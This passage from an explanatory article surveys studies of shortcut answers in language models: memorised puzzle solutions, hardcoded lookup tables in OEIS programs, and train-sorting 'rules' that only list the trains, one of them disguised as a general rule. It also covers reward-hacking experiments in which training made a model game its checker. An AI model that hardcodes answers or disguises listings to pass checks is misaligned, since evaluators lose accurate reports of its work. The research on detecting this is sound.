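| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | no |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | no |
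| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | yes |

Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average when there are no real effects. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop was significant.

The last column of the table concerns a flaw in the benchmark. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers had not grown much, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger ones. In the toy template, for example, the published ranges require a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, according to the ICLR Blogposts critique. The template therefore can't generate Sophie's question, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. By the critique's estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. That 4.5-point gap is about three quarters the size of the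 model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark, but the other templates may not be similar.

Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to write a short Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had shown the largest drop, then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its trouble seems to have been with calculating rather than working out what to calculate. The researchers found a better explanation than patterns learned in training for every model except Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral.

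The other 12 models may also have gotten worse, even though their changes were not statistically significant. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and 100 original questions are too few to reliably detect a drop even as large as the 7.1 points Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost, which was not significant. The models are related and answered the same questions, so the 19 drops are not independent evidence. A small general drop, caused partly by harder arithmetic, fits the results best. All 20 models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

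### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

The irrelevant clauses still have an effect under better statistics. In the analysis on ICLR Blogposts, all 25 models did significantly worse when the clauses were added, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-test this effect. The remaining dispute is whether the models' answers were unreasonable.

A re-run in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 templates with ten instances each. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant-clause questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

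The re-run responds to the objection that people usually mention facts for a reason. If a question includes the fact that five kiwis are small, a reader may reasonably suppose that they shouldn't count. Some of the rejected clauses were clearly faulty. In one, a review changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which lowers his score.

But the audit may have rejected too many clauses. One of them described how much the same bags had held last season, which has no obvious bearing on this season's bags. The audit may also be circular, because a language model that mistakes irrelevant clauses for relevant ones will remove exactly the questions that fool language models. This worry is less serious because Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. However, the two judges often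 disagreed, and Opus had written the clauses itself. The objection also doesn't justify o1-preview's answer about the school supplies, since that question asked for the current price. Neither the original experiment nor the re-run gave the questions to people, which would show how many of the clauses are really misleading.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Another way to look for memorised patterns is to make a familiar question easier. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* and edited each one slightly to make the answer obvious. They called the edited versions "unpuzzles".

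One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. For all of them to end up one colour, the other two groups must both reach zero, so their starting sizes must differ by a multiple of three. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

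Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3, which scored highest on the easy versions, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human readers found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of these were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it reasoned from the fact that the old proof of impossibility no longer applied and did not mention that the two equal groups could pair off.

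Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models tested did better on these:

| Model | Unpuzzle (%) | Same logic, new setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 75 | 80 |

This is good evidence that the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. It didn't cause all of them, since o1 still got 41% of the rewritten questions wrong. Language models rewrote the questions, with people checking the results, and may also have made some of them clearer.

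Newer studies have found the same effect. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and reworded any that had a second valid answer. Leading models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the original puzzle's solution.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models, a comparison that the kiwi questions lack. In one riddle a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because three days have passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on 30 real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, whereas a hundred people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered questions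 still ask how the event is possible, which hints at a trick, but this didn't mislead most people.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they got its altered version wrong. Harder arithmetic or vague wording wouldn't easily produce that pattern. All the models answered without extended reasoning, though, so these scores may understate what they can do with it.

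### Interpreting a drop, or the lack of one

A lower score after rewording shows that the change affected the model's performance, but not why. Researchers can attribute the drop to memorised patterns only if the new question is clear and no harder than the old one. The unpuzzles come closer to meeting this condition than GSM-Symbolic does, and rewriting them in a new setting separates the effect of familiar wording from that of familiar logic. A model that relies on a remembered answer may still have the general method, since one that fails the chameleon version but solves the football-fan version can evidently do the reasoning.

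If the score holds up, the model can't have been relying on memorised answers to the exact questions. It may still have memorised a procedure for that type of question, but in the toy problem that procedure is the intended rule, so using it would hardly count as a shortcut. The reworded questions may also be less new than they look. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes making equivalent versions of logic grid puzzles by having Claude paraphrase them or replace their categories, or by shuffling the clues. A model whose training data contain such versions can do well on a reworded test partly because it has practised on near-copies.

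Changing the question also tests the model rather than a particular answer, because the model answers each version from scratch. A renaming test instead keeps fixed one rule that the model returned.

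## Programs that generate integer sequences

Once a model has written a program, anyone can test it on new inputs without querying the model again. Integer sequences suit this kind of test because a program for the primes or the squares should keep giving correct terms for as long as it runs. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database that mathematicians contribute to, gives each sequence a name, comments and its first terms.

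In *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks*, O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from OEIS entries. The first version had 500 sequences, and a revision in October 2025 has 1,000. The prompt includes a sequence's name and comments but not its list of terms. The model must write a Python program that takes a number n and prints the nth term within a time limit of either half a second or four seconds. The program must not contain a lookup table of the terms. Half of the sequences are among the oldest in OEIS. The other half were added after July 2024, so they are less likely to have been in models' training data. Each half has 250 sequences that OEIS labels "easy" and 250 that it labels "hard".

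### An algorithm and a table

One of the easy sequences consists of the numbers that are not squares: 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 and so on. The following program counts upwards and skips the squares (isqrt gives the square root, rounded down):

```
from math import isqrt

def term(n):
    k = 0
    while n > 0:
        k += 1
        if isqrt(k)**2 != k:
            n -= 1
    return k
```

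This one stores ten terms:

```
def term(n):
    return [2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13][n - 1]
```

Both programs pass a test on the first ten terms. The table has no eleventh entry, so it stops with an error instead of returning the eleventh term, 14. Other shortcuts can last a little longer. A program that adds 1 to n for the first two terms, 2 for the next four and 3 from then on is right up to the twelfth term, 15, but gives 16, a square, for the thirteenth. Detecting a longer table requires testing a later term, which is easy to supply for this sequence. The 10,000th non-square is 10,100, and a table would need 10,000 entries to return it.

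A program can be tested on later terms of a sequence only if someone knows them. *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022) notes that OEIS sequences are expected to be infinite but that each entry can list only finitely many terms. OEIS labels a sequence "hard" if its next term is unknown and may be difficult to find, so many hard sequences are listed only up to the last known term. One of them, which begins 1, 3, 6, 9, 14, gives the Ramsey numbers R(3, n), the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know each other or n who are all strangers. When O'Malley and colleagues built the benchmark, mathematicians had settled only nine terms, so a table of those nine would pass every available test.

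### A model that reads the code

O'Malley and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4o, read each program and decide whether it used a table to cheat. The instructions, included in the first version of the benchmark (O'Malley, Bhattarai and Santos, 2024), allow a few stored terms where the program needs them. For example, a program for the Fibonacci numbers must be given the first two terms, because each later term is the sum of the two before it. If GPT-4o flags a program, that program scores zero for the whole sequence, even if every term is right.

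To validate the detector, one of the authors judged 170 programs by the same instructions without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts:

| | GPT-4o flagged it | GPT-4o cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Human flagged it | 54 | 0 |
| Human cleared it | 26 | 90 |

GPT-4o and the human agreed on 144 programs, which is 85%, although the paper gives 86%. If each had flagged as many programs but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 51%. GPT-4o flagged every program the human flagged, but the human disagreed with about a third of GPT-4o's flags. In the revised version, O'Malley and colleagues gave GPT-4o six sequences with the human's verdicts, and agreement rose to 95% on a new set of programs.

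The higher figure means that GPT-4o had become good at applying this rater's idea of a lookup table. Another rater might classify some programs differently, and O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is partly subjective. The original instructions also gave the detector only the code, without the sequence's name or the time limit, so it had to guess what the program was supposed to calculate when deciding whether a table was unnecessary.

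A shortcut can also take the form of a polynomial instead of a table. Some polynomial of degree nine or less passes through any ten values, and its coefficients can hold the same information as a table of those values. The polynomial through the first ten non-squares gives −121 as the eleventh term. Running the program for one more term would expose the shortcut, but a reader looking for stored terms might miss it.

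O'Malley and colleagues misread a program by Llama 405B, which they describe as correct but too slow. The program should list the primes p for which a square and a different cube both lie between p and the next prime. The published version looks for a cube only after it has found a square, so it misses the first term, 7, where the cube 8 comes before the square 9. It would start the sequence at 23.

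### How often models wrote tables

These are some results from the revised benchmark. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of programs the detector flagged, and the last gives the average score with the four-second limit. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were added later and apparently tested only on the recent sequences.

| Model | Flagged, easy recent | Flagged, hard recent | Flagged, hard oldest | Score, hard recent |
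|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 22.0 | 47.2 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 22.0 | – | 22.0 |
| o4-mini | 5.2 | 14.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| o3 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 29.7 |
| o1 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 2.4 | 8.4 | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 | 7.6 | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 31.7 |

Every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which had no flags, wrote more tables for the hard recent sequences than for the easy ones. O'Malley and colleagues suggest that models may fall back on memorised values when a task is difficult.

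Models probably wrote some of the tables from memory. All seven models in this table with results for both sets had fewer flags on the recent hard sequences than on the oldest ones, whose terms have been online for decades. But the oldest hard sequences include famous unsolved problems, so models may also have had fewer alternatives to writing a table. Models also wrote tables for recent sequences, so they must have worked out some of the values while reasoning, taken them from the comments or made them up.

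Stronger models did not always write fewer tables. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest rates of tables on the recent hard sequences and one of the lowest scores in this selection. O'Malley and colleagues also point out that o3 wrote more tables than o1, but the difference, 30 programs out of 250 against 23, could easily be due to chance. The rise from 56 programs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is stronger evidence.

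GPT-5's zero is harder to interpret. Its score on hard sequences was close to the best, so it evidently did well without stored terms. But if the detector wrongly flagged even 1% of clean programs, the chance of no flags in 500 programs would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model, also had no flags on the 500 oldest sequences but was flagged on 14.8% of the recent hard ones. The detector may not have worked properly in some runs. GPT-5 Pro had no flags either, but averaged only 5.8 on the hard sequences, which suggests many of its programs were missing or never finished.

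Some of the older figures should also be read with caution. For nine models, the rates on the oldest sequences are identical to those in the first version, including 73.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on hard sequences. These rates presumably come from the detector before it had the six examples, when many of its flags were false alarms.

### Is a table cheating?

O'Malley and colleagues call a flagged program "cheating". The models' instructions explicitly banned lookup tables, including stored values that "can be computed without hardcoding". A model that writes a table of non-squares has broken this instruction for no good reason.

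It is less clear what the rule requires for the Ramsey numbers. A program can in principle calculate R(3, n) by checking every possible pattern of acquaintance in a group. Six people form 15 pairs, which gives 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, a manageable number. Nine people form 36 pairs, which gives 2^36, or about 69 billion, far too many for Python to check in four seconds. A cleverer search gets further, but according to an OEIS comment, just ruling out 42 as the tenth term took "a massive computer search".

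The values can be computed without hardcoding, but not within the time limit. A general program would score for the first few terms and then run out of time, while a table of hardcoded values would score full marks if the detector missed it and zero otherwise. The table is more useful to someone who needs the ninth Ramsey number, which a mathematician would also look up. But the benchmark was meant to elicit an algorithm, so by that standard the table is a shortcut.

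Programs also differ in how much they store. A Fibonacci program needs the first two terms, and a program for a more complicated recurrence may need a dozen. For the sequence of primes with a square and a cube between them, o3's program kept a growing list of primes to speed up later checks. It calculated the list as it ran, so the list would have continued correctly for any n.

The word "cheating" also implies an attempt to deceive, and a flag is poor evidence of that. A flagged program might include a comment stating openly that its table holds known values. The benchmark gives a zero to any answer without working code, even one that admits no fast method exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also uses a language model to score code for stored test cases, from 0 to 100, but an honest statement that the task is impossible scores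 0 for hardcoding, the same as a genuine general program. Claiming a general solution while handling only the given examples counts as hardcoding.

### Newer models and other checks

The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different benchmark, *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026), which tests programs that calculate a number or a new object from a mathematical object such as a permutation or a graph. Models received a description and at most five worked examples for each of the 2,329 tasks, and their programs then ran on 5.52 million hidden cases, about 2,400 per task on average. Dan also scanned the code mechanically for large stored tables and for branches that checked for the examples shown. The scan found neither in the runs of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other commercial models.

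This is encouraging, but the models had less incentive to store answers here, since storing five examples would barely help on thousands of hidden cases. Storing nine Ramsey numbers is enough for a full score. The scan looked for large tables and might have missed one with only nine entries.

Dan's results also show that a program can fail on new cases without being a shortcut. One task was to take a list of whole numbers in decreasing order and count how many exceed 0, how many exceed 1, and so on. Qwen3-235B wrote a perfect program from the description alone. Given the description and five examples, it wrote a program that got only 0.06% of the hidden cases right. That program also failed on all five examples, so it was faulty rather than a shortcut.

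Length is another way to recognise a table. *The program is still there* (2026) counts a program search as a failure if the program it finds is no shorter than the terms it reproduces. A plain table always fails this test, because it contains the terms. The counting program for non-squares is also longer than a list of ten terms, so the test needs a much longer list to distinguish that program from a table.

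Shorter programs seem more likely to give correct later terms, which is consistent with the counting argument about small sets of rules. In *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) trained a small neural network to propose programs for OEIS sequences, and kept the smallest and the fastest program that reproduced each sequence's listed terms. They tested these programs on 100 further terms. Among the programs that finished in time, 90.57% of the smallest and 77.51% of the fastest gave the right terms.

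The fast programs may have failed more often partly because they cut their loops too short. One common subroutine needs roughly √(2x) steps for an input x, and the programs estimated this with simple formulas such as 2 + x/5. As speed became more important, the estimates grew less steeply with x, and some that the system tried were too low. A loop just long enough for the listed terms can be too short for later ones.

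The strongest check is a proof that covers every input. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write programs from OEIS descriptions. They compared the programs first with the listed terms, then with existing programs for the same sequences on inputs from 0 to 200 and six others up to 5,001. They took 200 of the programs that passed and proved that each one agrees with the existing program on every input.

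In one example, a is n divided by 3 and rounded down, and b is the remainder. The existing program calculates a² − a + n, while DeepSeek's calculates a(a + 2) + b. Since n = 3a + b, both expressions equal a² + 2a + b. No finite table could pass this check, because the sequence keeps growing.

Models rarely wrote such proofs successfully in one attempt without feedback from the proof checker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none of the 200 equivalences, even though it had written one of the two programs in every pair. No other model proved more than three, while standard one-line proof scripts proved 21.

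A proof of this kind also needs a second program that is already trusted. Lin and Chen left out every sequence whose existing program relied on a search with an artificial cut-off, because that program might be wrong for large inputs. Sequences like the Ramsey numbers have no trusted program that is fast enough to test against.

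## Logical rules for sorting trains

The names in a train-sorting puzzle are arbitrary, so a correct rule should still work when train0 is renamed t1. If it stops working, the rule depended on the name. Helff and colleagues built this renaming test and used it on 14 language models. They found that several models had listed the given trains instead of finding a rule, and attributed this to RLVR, training in which a checker's verdict is the reward. Their own training runs show that RLVR can produce such listings, but it is less certain that RLVR explains the differences between the released models.

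### Trains, cars and a hidden rule

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each task describes some trains and their cars, with attributes such as colour, length and type of wall. Half of the trains travel east and half travel west. The model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that picks out the eastbound trains.

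A program generates each task by drawing a hidden rule, making up random trains and labeling each one by the rule until it has enough trains for each direction. The easiest of the 20 levels has two trains and a rule with one condition, and the hardest has 32 trains and a rule with five conditions. The levels are grouped into four tiers (basic, easy, medium and hard), each with 250 test tasks.

The checker runs the model's rule and tests whether it is true of every eastbound train and false of every westbound one, without comparing that rule with the hidden one. The check is extensional, so a rule that just lists the eastbound trains could pass.

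### One rule and two listings

Helff and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trains:

| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | east |
| train1 | car1 | blue | west |

The intended rule is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. In Prolog, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any object:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
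```

A plain case listing just restates the labels:

```
eastbound(train0).
westbound(train1).
```

GPT-5 mini gave an answer of this kind on one of the medium tasks, declaring train0, train1 and so on up to train9 eastbound. GPT-5 disguised its listing as a rule. For the two trains, the same trick would look like this:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).
```

With more eastbound trains, the rule needs one such condition for each, joined by "or". Each car belongs to only one train, so naming a car identifies its train. But the answer looks like a general rule, and someone skimming the output could easily mistake it for one.

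### The renaming test

The test uses a single answer from the model and checks it twice:

1. The checker runs the answer on the original trains.
2. A program gives every train and car a new name and uses that name wherever the old one appeared. Colours, lengths and directions stay the same.
3. The checker runs the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed trains.
4. The answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original trains and fails on the renamed ones.

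In the example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while train1 becomes t2 and its car becomes c2. The correct labels are now east for t1 and west for t2.

| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a red car | pass | pass | c1 is red and c2 is blue |
| Plain listing | pass | fail | it gives no direction for t1 |
| Disguised listing | pass | fail | no train has a car called car0 |

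A rule that contains no names always gives the same result before and after renaming. If Prolog derives that train0 is eastbound, replacing every old name in the derivation with the new one gives a valid derivation that t1 is eastbound, because the rule itself has no names to replace. The same argument works in reverse, so no westbound train becomes eastbound.

Barring bugs, a failure therefore shows that the answer relied on train names somewhere. The answer may be only partly a list of names, since "has a red car, or is train7" would also fail.

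The test should not reuse any of the old names. If it only shuffled them, a rule that lists the eastbound trains by name would still pass half the time with two trains. With 20 trains, ten of them eastbound, it would pass one shuffle in 184,756, the number of ways to choose ten trains from 20. The published example uses new names, which removes this chance.

### How often models listed the trains

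These results cover most of the models. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. A rule counts as correct here if it passed the renaming test.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Correct rules, medium (%) | Correct rules, hard (%) | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 77 | 50 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 74 | 44 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 50 | 23 | 32 |
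| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 12 | 3 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | labelled no | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | presumed not | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | presumed not | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumed not | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two smaller Ministral models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo also had no shortcuts. (For GPT-5 mini at high effort, Helff and colleagues give 84 in their text, but their counts by tier add up to 83.)

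An extensional pass is much stronger evidence of a correct rule for some models than for others. On the hard tier, GPT-5 nano produced 184 shortcuts and about eight correct rules, so about 96% of its passes would have been shortcuts. The share was about 35% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and under 1% for GPT-5.

Nearly all the shortcuts came on medium and hard tasks, which Helff and colleagues explain as a fallback when finding a rule becomes too demanding. But difficulty can't fully explain the shortcuts, because OLMo-3 32B found about as few correct rules on these tiers as GPT-5 nano did and never resorted to names, while GPT-5 nano did so 331 times. The pattern also comes mostly from GPT-5 nano, which produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts from all models.

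With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts and also more correct rules. Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use the extra reasoning to find ways around the checker. Alternatively, a model that reasons longer may test its candidate rules against the trains, find that none fits, and list the trains as a last resort. With less reasoning, it might output a wrong rule without detecting the error. The reasoning traces could help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI does not release them.

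The shortcuts seem to have earned no credit in the benchmark's published scores. Helff, Omar and colleagues report that GPT-5 nano scored 10% on the medium tier and 2% on the hard tier. Its run cost $2.81 in both papers, so the outputs are probably the same. If the shortcuts had counted as correct, the scores would have been about 71% and 77%. The extensional check in the later study therefore seems to show what a weaker checker would have accepted.

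### What the prompt forbids

The published SLR-Bench prompt asks for a Prolog rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body" that uses only the given predicates and separates the trains perfectly. It also tells the model to "aim to find the shortest correct rule". It does not explicitly forbid naming particular trains or cars.

A plain listing breaks these instructions because it consists of bare facts and has no body. The disguised listing is harder to fault because it has the required form, uses a permitted predicate and separates the trains. It is longer than the hidden rule on most tasks, but it may be the shortest rule the model could find. However, in their short version of the task, Helff and colleagues ask for the "key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes", which no listing provides.

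The disguise makes the listing harder to spot, but it is weak evidence that models are concealing their shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed models to do so. However, the prompt requires a rule with a body, so a model that listed the trains and followed the formatting instructions would produce the same text.

### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that used a shortcut is in that group, but so are OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B, which used none. These two are open models from the Allen Institute for AI, so their training is documented, whereas the researchers had to guess how the OpenAI models were trained.

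The Ministral models are a doubtful control. Helff and colleagues label them as reasoning models trained without RLVR. Mistral's technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), describes a reasoning version and an instruction-following version of each size. Mistral trained the reasoning versions with reinforcement learning on maths and code, and the instruction-following versions on preference judgements from another model. If the test used the reasoning versions, the label looks wrong, and they are further examples of models that had such training but did not take shortcuts. If it used the instruction-following versions, they are not the reasoning models the comparison needs.

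Ministral-3 14B also had few opportunities to take a shortcut. Only half of its outputs were valid Prolog, and nearly all the valid ones were correct rules. When it couldn't solve a task, the checker usually couldn't run its output, so the output couldn't be a working listing either.

The best comparison among the released models is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B. According to Helff and colleagues, the newer model had the same training setup but longer RLVR, and its shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000. This fits their explanation, although shortcuts were still rare. The newer model also scored 81% on the basic tier, against 99% for the older one, so the extra training changed more than its use of names.

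### Two training runs

A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a pre-RLVR version of OLMo-3 7B on SLR-Bench tasks for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy received its reward from the extensional check and the other from the renaming test. Throughout training, they scored both copies' answers with both checks, with a maximum reward of 10.

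In the extensional run, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps. After that, the extensional score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. If a pass earned all 10 points and a failure earned none, roughly 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. In the other run, the two scores stayed together.

This shows that an extensional check can teach a model to use names, and that rewarding only answers that still pass after renaming can prevent it. The experiment had one reported run of each kind, with a fairly small model, so the size and timing of the gap could differ elsewhere. It also trained the model on these same tasks, whereas the released OLMo-3 7B had been through RLVR on other material. That model used no shortcuts here, which makes sense if it had never been rewarded for listings. Whether a model learns shortcuts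 probably depends on whether the checkers used in training accept them, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which checkers were used to train GPT-5 nano.

### Rules that fit by accident

The renaming test leaves colours and lengths alone, so it can't detect a rule that fits them by accident. Suppose the hidden rule is that eastbound trains have a long car, and the model sees these two:

| Train | Colour of its car | Length of its car | Direction |
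|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | long | east |
| train1 | blue | short | west |

The rule "has a red car" passes on these trains both before and after renaming, because t1's car is still red. A third train with a short red car, travelling west, would show that the rule is wrong. The mistake is understandable here, since two trains don't show whether colour or length matters.

A rule is less likely to fit by chance when there are more trains, but a model can still make one fit by adding alternatives. It can describe each eastbound train in enough detail to single it out ("has a long red car with a railing, or has a short green car with three wheels...") until the rule covers them all. Such a rule still lists individual cases, but because it uses descriptions instead of names, it still works after the trains are renamed.

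SLR-Bench's design rules out some of these accidents. On the first five levels, eastbound and westbound trains differ only in the attributes that the hidden rule uses. From level six on, the generator draws the trains' attributes freely, so some accepted rules may fit by accident. Helff, Omar and colleagues found that about 20% of all outputs had eight or more conditions, and 14% of those passed. The hidden rules have at most five conditions, but that count leaves out those that only link a train to its cars, so some of the long answers may be the hidden rule written out in full.

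Accuracy under the renaming test could therefore overstate how often models found the hidden rule. The second training run has the same problem, because a model that learned to list trains by description would pass both checks and the gap between them would stay at zero.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

Most checker mistakes do less damage in training than accepting a listing does. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the outcome depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

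Suppose a checker passes wrong answers with probability a and fails right answers with probability d, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − d on average and a wrong one earns a. The usual training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so what counts is the difference:

J = 1 − a − d

With a = 0.2 and d = 0.1, J is 0.7, and the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. It learns nothing at J = 0 and gets worse when J is negative.

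An extensional check passes every complete listing and rejects most other wrong rules, so its errors aren't random. If a model rarely writes listings at the start, the checker's average error rate looks tiny, but training can make listings common. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

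### A checker that reads two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, asked when training makes such shortcuts more common. Write p for the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q for the share of accepted answers that are shortcuts. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the probability of a correct one is p × (1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

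p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while doing worse at the intended task, therefore occurs when q grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in p.

Two influences determine whether q grows. Shortcuts contribute to each training update in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. The other influence, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, arises because learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones can also make shortcuts more or less likely. The share grows exactly when

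leakage + q × D² > 0

D measures how much the weight change that favours shortcuts differs from the one that favours correct answers. The second term is never negative, so only negative leakage can suppress shortcuts.

In simulations of a simple choice problem, the outcome depended on the initial share of shortcuts among accepted answers. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout.

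Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to given rules. For example, if the rules turn 1 into 4, 2 into 7 and 3 into 9, then 3121 becomes 9474. The checker read only the last two digits, here 74. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, such as 5574, so copying the hint was enough to pass.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% shortcuts and 40% answers that the checker rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

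Moya and colleagues prevented this with audits. They checked some or all of the accepted answers in full and adjusted each training update to make the shortcuts they found less likely. They also removed the part of the adjustment that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a shortcut, reducing shortcuts at a fixed acceptance rate must increase correct answers by the same amount. The model got 97.2% right when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

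The fine-tuning and the hints had both demonstrated the shortcut, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a shortcut the model already knows. In the train experiment, the model apparently had to discover its listings without help, which may be why the gap took about 250 steps to appear.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem can't be detected from the checker's verdicts alone. Two versions of a training run could have identical prompts, answers and verdicts, even though "correct" means that all the digits are right in one and only that the last two are right in the other. No program given only this shared record can tell whether the accepted answers include errors. Detecting them requires information about what the task requires. The renaming test provides this for trains by including the rule that names shouldn't matter.

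### Claims without a proof

In some tasks, a model can choose between an honest attempt that might fail and a claim that the checker has no way to refute. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this choice with problems in Datalog, a simple logic language related to Prolog. Here is a shortened example:

- Facts: p1 and p2.
- Rules: p3 follows from p1 and p2. p4 follows from p6.
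- Question: Does p4 follow?

It doesn't, because nothing establishes p6. To show this, the model can list everything that does follow, namely p1, p2 and p3, and a program can confirm that the list is complete. If the goal did follow, the model could give a proof instead. The reward was:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable", with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable", without a valid proof | b |
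| "Underivable", with a valid list | r |
| "Underivable", with an invalid list | 0 |

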